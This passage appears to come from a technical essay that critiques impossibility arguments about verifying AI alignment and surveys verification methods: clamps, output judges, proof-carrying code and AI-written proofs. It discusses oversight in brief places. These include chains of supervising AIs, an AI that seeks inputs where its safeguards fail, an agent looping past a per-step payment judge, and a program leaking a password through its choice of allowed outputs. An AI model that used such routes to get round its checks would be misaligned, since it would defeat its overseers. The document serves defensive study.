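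This guarantee holds only in the limit, with no useful bound on how long it takes, and the method is far too slow for practical use. A system that trusts its own later probabilities also does not automatically produce a safe line of successors. *Tiling Agents* lists a 2018 post titled "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard". Small risks also add up. If each of 1,000 changes carries an independent 0.1% risk of harm, the probability that at least one causes harm is about 63%.

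Demski and colleagues study agents that maximize expected utility. They say that one agent trusts another if the first would not prefer to modify the second. They use updateless decision theory, in which an agent asks what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. They prove that an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it chooses its responses to all possible situations in one calculation and the outcome depends only on its behaviour. They find this result unsatisfying because the single calculation decides everything, leaving no later decision to trust.

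When the agent instead chooses each response as the situation arises, the proof must also assume, roughly, that the agent's separate choices never coordinate badly. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable". Even a perfect theorem of this type would show only that an agent will want to stay as it is. The theorem could hold for an agent with harmful goals just as well as for one with good goals, so people would still need a separate reason to think the initial agent was safe.

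### Panigrahy and Sharan's impossible task

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use a related argument to reach a more dramatic conclusion. They claim that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. The claim depends on their definitions:

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a false answer, though it may answer "don't know".
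- A group of people *trust* a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has a nonzero probability of solving it too.

One task is to say whether a program halts on every input. Suppose first that the AI system A always finishes and gives the same answer each time. The proof uses a program G that runs A to check whether G itself halts on every input. If A answers yes, G loops forever, and otherwise G halts. An accurate A cannot answer yes, because G would then loop forever and the answer would be false. So if A is accurate, G always halts. People who trust A assume it is accurate, so they can prove that G always halts, although A cannot say so.

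The full proof also covers systems that may run forever or answer at random. It replaces the call to A with a check of a recorded run of A. Panigrahy and Sharan state, as a separate lemma, that A can never answer "yes" about this program. That is too strong, since an inaccurate system could answer "yes" about every program. The answer would be wrong for this program, because it would then call itself forever on one of its inputs. But their main theorem assumes that A is accurate, so the proof still works.

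Without trusting A, the people can prove only that if A is accurate, then G halts. A may well be able to prove this too. To conclude that G halts, the people add the premise that A is accurate, just as people who accept a theory T can add Con(T) and prove things that T doesn't. If the premise is false, their conclusion may be false too. For example, if a bug makes A answer yes, G loops forever while the people who trust A still believe it halts.

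The same construction works on humans. Suppose a program asks a mathematician called Ana whether it will halt, then loops forever if she says yes and stops after a minute otherwise. If Ana is accurate, she can't say yes, so the program halts, and colleagues who trust her can prove that it does. By the same argument, Ana would fall short of human-level reasoning, although the only thing she can't do is correctly give an answer that would become false if she gave it. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that humans reason better than AI in general, but the name "human-level reasoning" makes the result sound like a shortcoming of machines.

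Panigrahy and Sharan also give a safety version in which the program enters a harmful state if A classifies it as harmless and otherwise does nothing harmful. This closely resembles the earlier program that submits itself to a verifier, and an engineer could again replace it with a program that behaves the same and that A can approve. They acknowledge that a system could still solve "a vast number of interesting instances". They suggest that programs which call the system may not be far-fetched once AI has general-purpose abilities. That is plausible, but the argument applies only to programs that also query the system about themselves and then do the opposite of its answer.

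Allowing A some error doesn't remove the problem. Suppose that whenever A outputs "halts" with probability above zero, that probability must be within 0.25 of the program's true probability of halting. Panigrahy and Sharan build a program that runs A repeatedly to estimate how often it outputs "halts", then loops forever if the estimate is above half and halts otherwise. If A outputs "halts" 90% of the time, the program hardly ever halts, and if A outputs it 10% of the time, the program nearly always does. A can meet the standard only by always outputting "don't know", in which case the program halts with probability at least 99%.

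A time limit doesn't help either. A program can query A on whether the program will fail to halt within N steps, halt at once if A answers yes, and otherwise loop forever. If A is accurate, it can't answer yes until about N steps have passed, when the program can no longer make that answer false by halting. Someone who trusts A can give a short proof of the same answer at any time, however large N is. The difficulty therefore comes from the program's use of A's answer and doesn't require an infinite search.

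### Gumbau Mezquita on systems that keep changing

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that nobody can certify in advance that a general AI system will remain safe as it modifies itself. The argument starts from an update rule, a program that takes the text of any program and returns the text of its next version. A safety property here depends only on what a program computes, and a program that never gives any output lacks it. The theorem also requires the update rule to meet three conditions:

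- If two programs compute the same thing, so do their next versions.
- If a program never gives any output, its next version lacks the safety property.
- Some program that has the safety property loses it in the update.

A program is *stable* if it and its next version either both have the safety property or both lack it. Under the first condition, stability depends only on what the program computes. The other conditions ensure that some programs are stable and some are not. So, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it is stable.

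The theorem is correct, but it doesn't imply Gumbau Mezquita's corollary that no algorithm can take a program already known to be safe and determine whether its next version will be safe. The paper's own example is a counterexample. The property is "gives an output on every input", and the update keeps the program's output on input 0 but makes it run forever on all other inputs. The updated program always lacks the property, so an algorithm that always answers "the next version will lose the property" is correct for every program known to have it. Stability is undecidable in this example only because some programs may have lacked the property before the update.

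Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that lasting certification is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes, but a line of chess programs provides a counterexample. A program in this line is safe if it always answers with a legal move when given a position. The update rule first queries the current program for its version number. If the number is even, the next version adds two to it, searches two moves deeper, and keeps the final check that its move is legal. If the number is odd, the next version plays an illegal move. If the program never replies, the next version never replies either. This update rule meets all three conditions, so stability is undecidable. Yet if we start with a correct version 0, PA can prove by induction that every later version always plays legal moves, even though no two versions compute the same thing.

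The theorem therefore supports the claim that no algorithm can judge every possible change, but it does not rule out certifying some changes, or even an endless series of them. It also does not cover many realistic update rules. Two neural networks can give the same outputs but have different weights, so further training may change them in different ways, which violates the first condition. Similar theorems may hold for such rules, but they too would concern all possible programs.

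Gumbau Mezquita grants that the theorem doesn't apply if the designers allow only a small set of suitable changes, but thinks this sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement. Requiring a proof for each change is less restrictive, and it keeps out every unsafe change provided T is consistent. Gumbau Mezquita understates this benefit, saying that the requirement only stops a new version from running before anyone has checked it. If the verifier refuses a safe change, the system can keep its current version or look for another improvement.

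Another result is about testing. Suppose a verifier tests the first version of a system on input 0, the second on inputs 0 and 1, and so on. Each version could behave well on every tested input and badly on the next one, so the system would pass every test without ever being safe. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but Gumbau Mezquita extends it to every verifier that finishes in finite time, on the grounds that a verifier can examine only part of a system's behaviour. However, a short proof about even numbers covers every input to the program that adds 2s and 4s, and a proof checker can verify it without sampling the program's behaviour.

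Finally, Gumbau Mezquita considers supervising one AI system with a second, the second with a third, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor must be as expressive as the system it supervises, and assumes that the supervisor also modifies itself under an update rule like the one above. Each supervisor would then need its own supervisor, and the chain would never end. But a proof checker doesn't need to modify itself, and it can check a proof about a far more capable system by following the steps. In Milawa, 800 lines of code were enough to check the first replacement. So the chain can end with a program short enough for people to read and a theory they already accept.

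## Finite machines and the cost of checking them

The theorems of Turing, Rice and Gödel all depend on something unlimited, such as memory, running time or the range of inputs. Real computers have a fixed amount of memory, so a single program can in principle settle every safety claim about every such machine. In practice, the program would usually need far more time than anyone has.

### Searching every state

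A machine with n bits of memory, counting its disks and anything else that affects what it does next, has at most 2^n states. To check whether it is safe, we list its starting state, then keep adding every state it can reach in one step from a listed state, on any allowed input, until there are no new states to add. The list cannot grow beyond 2^n states, so the search ends even if the machine runs forever. The machine is safe exactly when no state on the list is bad.

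The finished list also gives a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA). The machine starts in a listed state, every step from a listed state leads to a listed state, and no listed state is bad. This is an invariance argument like the one about even numbers, so PA can settle every safety claim of this kind.

If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that Z, the program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC, is safe on a machine with unlimited memory. But if Z runs on a laptop and stops when the memory is full, tracing the whole run gives a proof in PA that settles whether Z does harm. That proof would be extremely long, whereas ZFC + Con(ZFC) has a short proof that Z is safe.

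Finite memory can also make a true safety claim false. Suppose the program that adds 2s and 4s keeps its total in 32 bits, so that the total goes back to 0 when it reaches 2^32. It still never reaches 7, because 2^32 is even. But the claim "after the first step, the total is never below 2", which holds with unlimited memory, is now false. If the program always adds 4, the total returns to 0 after 2^30 steps, or about a second at a billion steps per second.

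The number of states makes the search difficult. Just 34 bytes of memory have 2^272 possible states, more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. For a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, the number of states has about 39 billion digits. A program may reach only a tiny fraction of these states, but even that fraction is usually far too many to list.

### Language models with a limited input

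A neural network with fixed-precision weights and a bounded input is a finite machine too. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so it has about 10^4,814 possible inputs of full length. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a window of a million tokens has 10^5,000,000. Running the network on every input would settle any claim about its individual outputs. If the model picks its words at random, we can treat the random choices as extra inputs. An agent that writes files and runs programs has more memory than its network alone, but the agent and its computers together are still finite.

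Some theorems do say that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are undecidable to verify. These theorems concern idealised transformers without the limits of real ones. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied transformers that read a text and accept or reject it. They asked whether a program can tell, for any given transformer, if there is a text that it accepts. If accepting represents the bad outcome, this is the question of whether the transformer is unsafe. Their answer depends on the arithmetic and on the length of the text:

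| Arithmetic | Length of text | Can one program decide every case? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Unlimited | No |
| Precision that grows slowly with the length of the text | Unlimited | No |
| Any that a computer can carry out | Up to a given limit | Yes, but no known method is always fast |
| A fixed number of bits | Unlimited | Yes, but the worst cases take exponential time |

For the undecidable cases, Sälzer and colleagues built transformers that check whether a text describes a correct solution to a tiling puzzle. Solutions can be any size, and no program can decide which of these puzzles are solvable. Fixed precision has much the same effect as a limit on length, because a network that can represent only finitely many numbers cannot tell apart all the positions in a long enough text.

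In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) found that checking a somewhat different idealised transformer, also with fixed precision and texts of unlimited length, can take even more computing resources. Such a transformer can count so high that the shortest text it accepts may have a length doubly exponential in the transformer's size. Even 2^(2^10) is more than 10^308, and no context window could hold a text that long. The worst cases in the proof depend on such texts, which anyone verifying a real model could ignore.

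### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita, whose theorem on self-modification requires an update rule, also argues that finiteness does not rescue the verification of a system that never changes. The argument uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 about finite structures, meaning finite sets of objects with specified relations between them. For example, "if these objects stand in a queue, one of them is last" is true in every finite structure, but false of the infinite queue 0, 1, 2 and so on. Trakhtenbrot's theorem is that no program can list exactly the sentences that are true in every finite structure. (The sentences may talk about all objects or some objects, but not about all sets of objects.)

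To prove it, we can take any machine M and write a sentence φ that describes a complete run of M. The objects represent moments in time and squares on the tape, and the relations give M's state, its position and the symbols on the tape at each moment. φ requires M to start correctly, follow its rules at every step and eventually halt. Some finite structure satisfies φ if and only if M halts, so "not φ" is true in every finite structure exactly when M runs forever. If a program could list every sentence that is true in all finite structures, we could decide whether M halts by running M alongside the program until either M halted or "not φ" appeared on the list.

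The question is decidable for structures of any one size. Running M for about 1,000 steps is enough to find out whether a structure with 1,000 objects can satisfy φ. The question becomes undecidable when it covers every size at once, because finite structures can be arbitrarily large, just as halting runs can be arbitrarily long.

Melo and colleagues propose using only machines that halt. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can decide a safety claim about any one finite structure, but objects that a general AI needs a guarantee for whatever configuration it may adopt next. Limiting total memory, however, makes the problem decidable again. For instance, there are only finitely many machines with up to 10^30 bits of memory, so a program could in principle search them all.

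Even a claim about every memory size can have a short proof. If the program that adds 2s and 4s keeps its total in k bits, the total stays even and never reaches 7, whatever k is, because overflow only subtracts multiples of 2^k, which are even. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a program that recognises every truth of this kind, but it doesn't make any particular one unprovable.

Gumbau Mezquita makes a better argument about computing time. Chess on an ordinary board has about 10^44 positions, so a computer could in principle work out perfect play by reasoning backwards from the final positions. At 10^18 positions per second, this would take about 3 × 10^18 years. But the time needed depends on what we want to prove. Proving that a program always plays the best move might require a search like this, but the earlier proof that a chess program plays only legal moves does not.

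### NP-hardness and single networks

Computer scientists usually call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A problem is in the class NP if there is a fast way to check a proposed solution, and it is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every case of it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most experts expect no NP-hard problem has such a method, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

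In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. Each hidden unit in such a network computes a weighted sum s of its inputs and outputs max(0, s). Verifying the network means determining whether any input in a given range leads to a forbidden output.

Checking a network is hard because the network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose the puzzle is to make every condition in a list true at once, with conditions such as "A or not B or C". We give the network inputs a, b and c between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. A hidden unit that computes max(0, 1 − a − (1 − b) − c) outputs 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true. To rule out values between 0 and 1, we add the term a − max(0, 2a − 1), which is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between, and do the same for b and c. The network outputs the sum of all these terms. If an output of 0 is forbidden,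 finding an input that produces it means solving the puzzle.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports how seven verifiers performed on 100 networks that encode random puzzles like this. The puzzles had up to 100 variables, and so up to 2^100 combinations of true and false. Three of the verifiers settled all 100 correctly. This shows that many cases of an NP-hard problem can be easy, but it is not evidence against P ≠ NP, because random puzzles of this size are not especially hard for modern methods.

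NP-hardness has the same quantifier order as the no-judge claim. If P ≠ NP, then for every fast verifier there is some network on which it gives a wrong answer or none (∀V ∃N). This does not imply that there is a single network that every fast verifier fails on. NP-hardness describes how checking time grows over infinitely many networks of increasing size, not how long it takes to check any one of them.

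*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) presents five arguments as independent proofs that alignment is impossible. One of them takes a logical formula and constructs an AI policy that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on all others. The policy is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true for every input, and checking this is coNP-complete, which means that it is as hard as showing that an NP problem has no solution. The argument reasonably assumes that the AI architecture can represent any such formula. Yao overlooks that the same architecture can also represent formulas that are easy to check, such as "A or not A", so the argument doesn't show that every policy is hard to verify.

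Yao also says that the result still holds if we tolerate a small error rate, but the proof requires a tolerance below 1 in 2^m, where m is the number of input bits. There are only 2^m inputs, so if they all count equally, this tolerance does not allow even one bad input. If the tolerance is instead one in a billion, three billion tests on random inputs without a failure would give about 95% confidence that the error rate is within it, however large m is.

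Yao argues that we should consider the worst case, because a capable AI will search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. This is a good reason to want a system to be safe on every input, and to distrust random tests. But NP-hardness is about the worst case among *networks*. Seeking out unusual inputs does not make a system one of the networks that are hard to verify, although somebody could deliberately build such a network.

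### Agarwal's two barriers

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) combines NP-hardness with undecidability to conclude that no verifier can be sound, complete, and tractable at once. A verifier is sound if it certifies only aligned systems, complete if it certifies all aligned systems, and tractable if it is fast. This meaning of "sound" is different from the one used for theories.

Agarwal's Theorem 1 is that no sound and complete verifier is tractable. For ReLU networks, this holds if P ≠ NP, because verifying them is NP-hard. For architectures that can run any program, it follows from Rice's theorem, which implies that no verifier, however slow, is right about every system. Agarwal acknowledges that this undecidability result does not cover deployed language models with fixed context windows and finite precision, which leaves only the NP-hardness argument for them.

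Theorem 2 is that a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete. This rules out the same combination of three properties by a different argument, which assumes that for any finite set of inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned one behave identically on all of them. A tractable verifier can try only finitely many inputs, so it must give some such pair the same verdict. To avoid certifying the misaligned system, it must reject the aligned one too.

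Agarwal illustrates this with a system that has a single parameter θ. It takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above θ and 0 otherwise, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 and one with θ = 0.06 give the same outputs at 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, so these nine tests cannot distinguish them. But if a verifier can read θ, it only has to compare it with 0.05, so it is sound, complete and tractable for this family of systems.

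The proof of Theorem 2 therefore applies to people who can only query a system, such as customers who use a model over the internet, but not to developers, who can also read the weights. Agarwal claims that the barrier would remain even if P = NP, but if P = NP, a fast program could read a ReLU network's weights and decide the properties that Katz and colleagues studied.

Agarwal also describes what we can achieve by giving up one of the three properties. Giving up speed allows exact verification of moderately sized networks. Giving up completeness allows fast proofs over a limited range of inputs, and giving up soundness leaves statistical testing, which has some probability of certifying a bad system.

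Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. A fast method called interval bound propagation proved this for a region covering 49% of the square but failed for regions covering 64% or more. It failed because its estimates were crude, though Agarwal presents the failure as the gap that Theorem 2 guarantees. The 32 units divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, and within each piece the output is a linear function of the inputs. A laptop could therefore find the lowest output in every piece almost instantly and determine whether the output is at least 0.5 across the whole square.

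### What verifiers can prove

Interval bound propagation computes a range for each unit from the ranges of the units before it. Suppose a network computes max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − x) for x between 0 and 1. The output is always 1. But each term ranges from 0 to 1, so the method shows only that the output is between 0 and 2, which is not enough to prove that it is at least 0.4.

If we split the inputs at 0.5, one term is always at least 0.5 in each half, which proves the claim. To prove that the output is at least 0.9, we need ten pieces. If each of d inputs needed ten pieces, there would be 10^d combinations to check. The best verifiers reduce the need for splitting by tracking how each unit depends on the inputs. In this example, they would represent the terms as x and 1 − x, which add up to 1.

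The verifier α,β-CROWN, which works in this way, won the 2025 competition. In its main track it settled 2,575 cases, 1,493 by proof and 1,082 by finding a counterexample. These are some of its results, including some from an additional track:

| Networks | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 1,080 | 433 | 647 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
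| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 |

The ACAS Xu networks advise pilots which way to turn, and the properties to be verified cover whole ranges of aircraft positions and speeds. When researchers first verified the networks, some cases took days and others never finished. In 2025, three verifiers settled all 186 cases, with a limit of 116 seconds for each.

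The image results are much narrower, because each case concerns small changes to a single picture. Some of the VGG16 cases allow only one pixel to change. This is why that network, with 138 million parameters, can be easier to verify than a transformer with 76,000. For the transformers, α,β-CROWN had 100 seconds to prove that changing every colour value by up to 1/255 would not change the classification, and it left 75 of the 200 cases unsettled. The verifier's developers, who proposed this test, had removed the easiest cases. But they had also deliberately made the transformers small, and the transformers classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many as the transformer with 76,000.

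The input to each sentence filter is 30 numbers that a language model has computed from a sentence, so a proof about the filter does not cover the language model.

Verifiers also make mistakes. One test used 50 cases, each with a hidden counterexample to the property being checked. α,β-CROWN, whose developers had designed the test, found all 50, but two other verifiers declared 12 and 18 of the cases safe. Kaulen and colleagues also found that some counterexamples worked on one computer but failed on another because of rounding. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore not hold for the network that actually runs.

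Verification is still getting faster. Liam Davis and five co-authors (2026) sped up the verifiers α,β-CROWN and Marabou by trying out possible splits before choosing one. VNN-COMP (2026) scheduled the next competition for July 2026, so the 2025 results may understate what the best verifiers can now do.

Progress of this kind cannot overcome incompleteness. If ZFC is consistent, no faster computer or better search method will find a proof in ZFC that Z is safe with unlimited memory, but adding one new axiom gives a proof immediately. Faster computers or better search could settle the 75 unsettled transformer cases without a new axiom, because each claim already has a proof or a refutation in PA. The verifiers could not find it in 100 seconds.

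## Systems designed so that a proof exists

Proving a property of a trained network is hard because it requires analysing what the network computes. A designer can sometimes avoid this by putting a small piece of ordinary code between the network and the world, and proving a property of that code alone.

### A clamp and an interpreter

Suppose a neural network f sets the power of a water heater, in kilowatts, using sensor readings x. The designer passes its output through a clamp before it reaches the heater:

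u = max(0, min(10, f(x)))

The smaller of 10 and any other number is at most 10. The larger of that result and 0 is at least 0 and still at most 10. So the power u is always between 0 and 10. This proof uses no facts about f, so it holds even if f is a network that has a trillion parameters or was trained to wreck the heater, as long as only the clamp's output controls the heater.

An interpreter, which is a program that runs other programs, can have an equally simple proof. Suppose an interpreter runs any program P it is given and stores whatever P writes. If P stops, the interpreter compares the stored text with a fixed list of ten weather reports, one of which is a storm warning. It prints the text if the list contains it and the first report otherwise. No algorithm can decide for every P whether the interpreter will print anything, or whether it will print the storm warning. But the interpreter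 never prints anything that isn't on the list, because its only print instructions print entries from the list. The full proof also has to show that P can change only the memory the interpreter sets aside for it, which is a claim about the interpreter's fixed code, not about P.

### Building from proved parts

Both examples use a more general method, which starts with parts that have a property and combines them only by operations that preserve it. One such property is "the output is always between 0 and 10". If controllers A and B have it, so does a controller that outputs their average, and so does one that switches between them, even if an unverified network decides when to switch. Adding their outputs does not preserve the property, since 6 + 7 = 13. By induction, any controller that we build from clamped controllers by averaging and switching has the property, however many steps we take.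 There are infinitely many such controllers, and we know that each has the property without analysing it after we build it.

Rice's theorem doesn't prevent us from designing a system so that a proof exists, because this method doesn't require checking programs built in other ways. Type checkers in programming languages use the same idea. If two parts of a program each produce a whole number, the checker can establish that their sum is a whole number without computing either value.

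The property being proved has to cover whatever the parts share. Two heaters can together overload a 15-kilowatt circuit even if each has been correctly proved to draw at most 10 kilowatts.

### A judge for every output

Melo and colleagues apply this method to AI in a 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, and in a longer journal article in 2025. Since no program can decide for every model whether it is aligned, they propose that developers choose from the infinite list of models built from aligned parts by operations that preserve alignment.

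One way to make a proof possible is to add a filter that runs the model, passes its output to a judge, and replaces any output the judge rejects with a default that it accepts. The judge J(i, o) is a program that returns True if output o is acceptable for input i and False if it isn't. This design assumes that somebody has already written J and that every input has at least one acceptable output. Since J is a program, a search through all possible outputs will eventually find an acceptable one, but a practical system would need a default that is ready in advance. A simple example is a network that scores how likely a picture is to show a cat. Its scores may fall below 0 or above 1, so a clip function forces them into that range, which lets people read them as probabilities.

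This design guarantees that J accepts every output, but whether that amounts to alignment depends entirely on J. Melo and colleagues call writing J the main difficulty in practice, and say that decidability "is not a solution for the alignment problem". They also point out that the same method can produce a provably misaligned model. Good defaults can also be hard to find. If J rejects a self-driving car's next command, stopping may be sensible in a car park but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway.

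In the journal article, Melo and colleagues also recommend that every AI system be certain to halt, for example because a counter cuts it off after a fixed number of steps. They say this makes alignment decidable. That is true if inputs have a fixed length of L bits, because a program can then run the system on all 2^L of them. It isn't true in general if inputs can have any length. For example, the earlier program, which runs P for t steps and outputs 1 if P has halted by then and 0 otherwise, always halts. But if J rejects the output 1 and accepts 0, deciding whether this program is aligned means deciding whether P halts. Melo and colleagues suggest keeping the number of cases near 2^80 instead of, say, 2^1,000,000. At 10^18 cases per second, checking 2^80 would take two weeks.

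The filter is safe even if the model runs forever, because the model then never sends it an output and nothing reaches the world. Halting still matters because people want an answer, and because doing nothing can be harmful when the system is flying an aircraft.

Melo and colleagues suggest a second way to ensure halting, which is to give the system an objective that penalises time:

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

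R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a cost that grows with the running time t until it exceeds every possible reward. The article claims that this guarantees halting, but it does so only if the system actually pursues U, whereas a step counter halts the system whatever it pursues. Whether a trained system pursues the objective its designers chose is the inner alignment problem, which the article set out to address.

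Their warning about loops is more useful. An AI agent calls a model repeatedly, but the judge may look at only one output at a time. If J accepts every payment of up to $100, an agent that loops 1,000 times can spend $100,000 with approval at every step. The designer can fix this by having the payment system keep a running total and refuse any payment that would take it above $500. The total starts at $0 and no step takes it past $500, so it never exceeds $500, even if the loop never ends.

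### Letting the maker supply the proof

A filter checks every action while the system runs. If that is too slow, or if there is no harmless default, it is better to have a proof before the system starts. In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee described a way for a computer to accept programs from strangers on this basis, which became known as proof-carrying code. They tried it on packet filters, small programs that an operating system runs on each incoming network message to decide which application should receive it. A faulty filter could overwrite the operating system's own memory. The method works as follows:

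1. The host publishes a safety policy. For example, a filter may read only the message and write only to a small scratch area.
2. The maker sends the program together with a proof that it follows the policy.
3. The host works out, from the program's text, a mathematical statement that implies that the program follows the policy.
4. The host checks that the proof proves this statement. If it does, the host runs the program at full speed without further checks.

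Suppose a filter adds up the bytes of a message of length n, using a counter i that starts at 0. On each pass, the filter stops if i equals n; otherwise it reads byte i and adds 1 to i. The bytes are numbered 0 to n − 1, so the host needs a guarantee that i < n at every read. The maker supplies the fact that i ≤ n at the start of every pass. The host then needs proofs that 0 ≤ n, that i ≤ n and i ≠ n together imply i < n, and that i < n implies i + 1 ≤ n. All three proofs are trivial. In a longer program, finding the right fact may take great skill, but the maker does that work, and checking remains routine.

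No one can get an unsafe program accepted by changing it after the proof is written, because the host derives the statement to be proved from the changed program. The host rejects that program unless the old proof still works, in which case the changed program is also safe. The halting theorem is no obstacle because the host, like a verifier that can return "don't know", rejects some safe programs.

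An AI system can also write the program and its proof. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that language models are well suited to writing proofs because a checker rejects every invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if they produce nonsense. Kleppmann would trust AI-written code that came with a proof over handwritten code with its bugs.

### From 20 person-years to a few weeks

Until recently, cost was the main reason that so little software had proofs. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the usual example, the seL4 kernel, whose verification took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. The developers proved that the C code does what an abstract specification describes. They had designed the kernel with the proof in mind and avoided features of C that make proofs harder, such as pointers to local variables. CSER notes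 that many verification experts write code this way.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which are programs that feed a library huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watch for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the terms of the guarantee:

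- **Property:** the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code).
- **Inputs:** every input under 64 MB, at 239 particular entry points.
- **Surroundings:** a single-threaded, self-contained program on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a formal model of how Linux behaves.

The number of inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzz testing could never cover them all. Rocq checked the proofs, and the whole project took a few weeks. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow (writing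 past the end of a block of memory) in the widely used library libexpat.

Unlike seL4, these libraries were mostly written without a formal proof in mind. A system may therefore need less special design than the seL4 example suggests, because programmers usually have some reason to think their code won't crash, and a prover can try to turn that reason into a proof. Claude could not prove some programs safe, and Anthropic is also publishing their specifications, but a failed attempt doesn't show that no proof exists.

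Never crashing is a modest property, since a program can have it and still give wrong answers. EconoTimes points out that the proofs do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. In a few cases the project proved more. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the published standard.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove much richer properties of a single piece of software, libsignal, which is the reference implementation of the protocol behind the Signal messaging app. One of the properties is forward secrecy, which means roughly that a thief who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages. The proofs apply to the unmodified machine code and take up about 6.5 million lines of Lean. They rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which specify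 the security properties and describe how the processor behaves. A reader who trusts Lean's checker doesn't need to read the 6.5 million lines, but a mistake in the 26,000 could make the result worthless.

### What a proof leaves out

The clamp can still fail in practice, even though the proof about it is correct, because the proof covers only ordinary numbers. A faulty network may output NaN ("not a number"), a special value that computers use for the result of a meaningless calculation. For ordinary numbers, max(0, min(10, z)) and max(min(z, 10), 0) are always equal. But when z is NaN in Python, the first gives 10, which turns the heater up to full power, and the second gives NaN, which sends the heater a meaningless command.

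A power between 0 and 10 kilowatts may also be unsafe, because 10 kilowatts will boil the water if it stays on for long enough. To keep the temperature from going above 90 degrees, the designer can use the current temperature T in the clamp:

u = max(0, min(10, 90 − T, f(x)))

In a full 15-litre tank, a power of u kilowatts raises the temperature by slightly less than u degrees per minute. Suppose the controller sets the power once a minute. If T is at most 90, then u is at most 90 − T, so a minute later the temperature is at most T + u, which is at most 90. By induction, water that starts below 90 degrees never exceeds 90, whatever the network outputs.

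This guarantee is more useful than the first one, but it depends on facts about the world. If the thermometer reads 5 degrees too low, the water can climb to almost 95. If half the water has leaked away, the same power heats the rest twice as fast, and water at 80 degrees can reach 99 within a minute. In both cases the mathematics is correct but an assumption is false, and using a better proof checker or a stronger theory would not reveal the error.

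People can test such assumptions but can't prove them. In Anthropic's project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how Python programs behave. To check whether the interpreter behaves like CPython, the standard implementation, the project ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, leaving roughly 850 disagreements, which were all known edge cases according to OpenNET. The library proofs similarly leave out multithreading, code that a program loads while it runs, and faulty hardware.

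Bugs can also exist in the software underneath the verified program. The kirancodes.me blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzz testing a zlib implementation with a correctness proof in Lean. The tests revealed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. The proof had assumed that this code worked.

In other cases every assumption is true but the property is too weak. The interpreter I prints only weather reports from a list of ten, so each report can encode one digit. If somebody runs I once an hour with a program that has access to a six-digit password, the program can reveal the password in six hours by its choice of reports, even though I prints nothing outside the list. To protect the password, the designer would have to prove that the choice of report doesn't depend on it.

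As proofs get easier to produce, choosing the right property and the right model becomes a larger share of the work. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells help with this, say in *The proof is in the spec* that it is already the bottleneck. In one case they discuss, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code had an AI model restate a piece of software in Lean, and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it does not show that the software is correct, because a proof applies only to the model and specification it uses. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the field but gets little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people use the phrase for so many different things.

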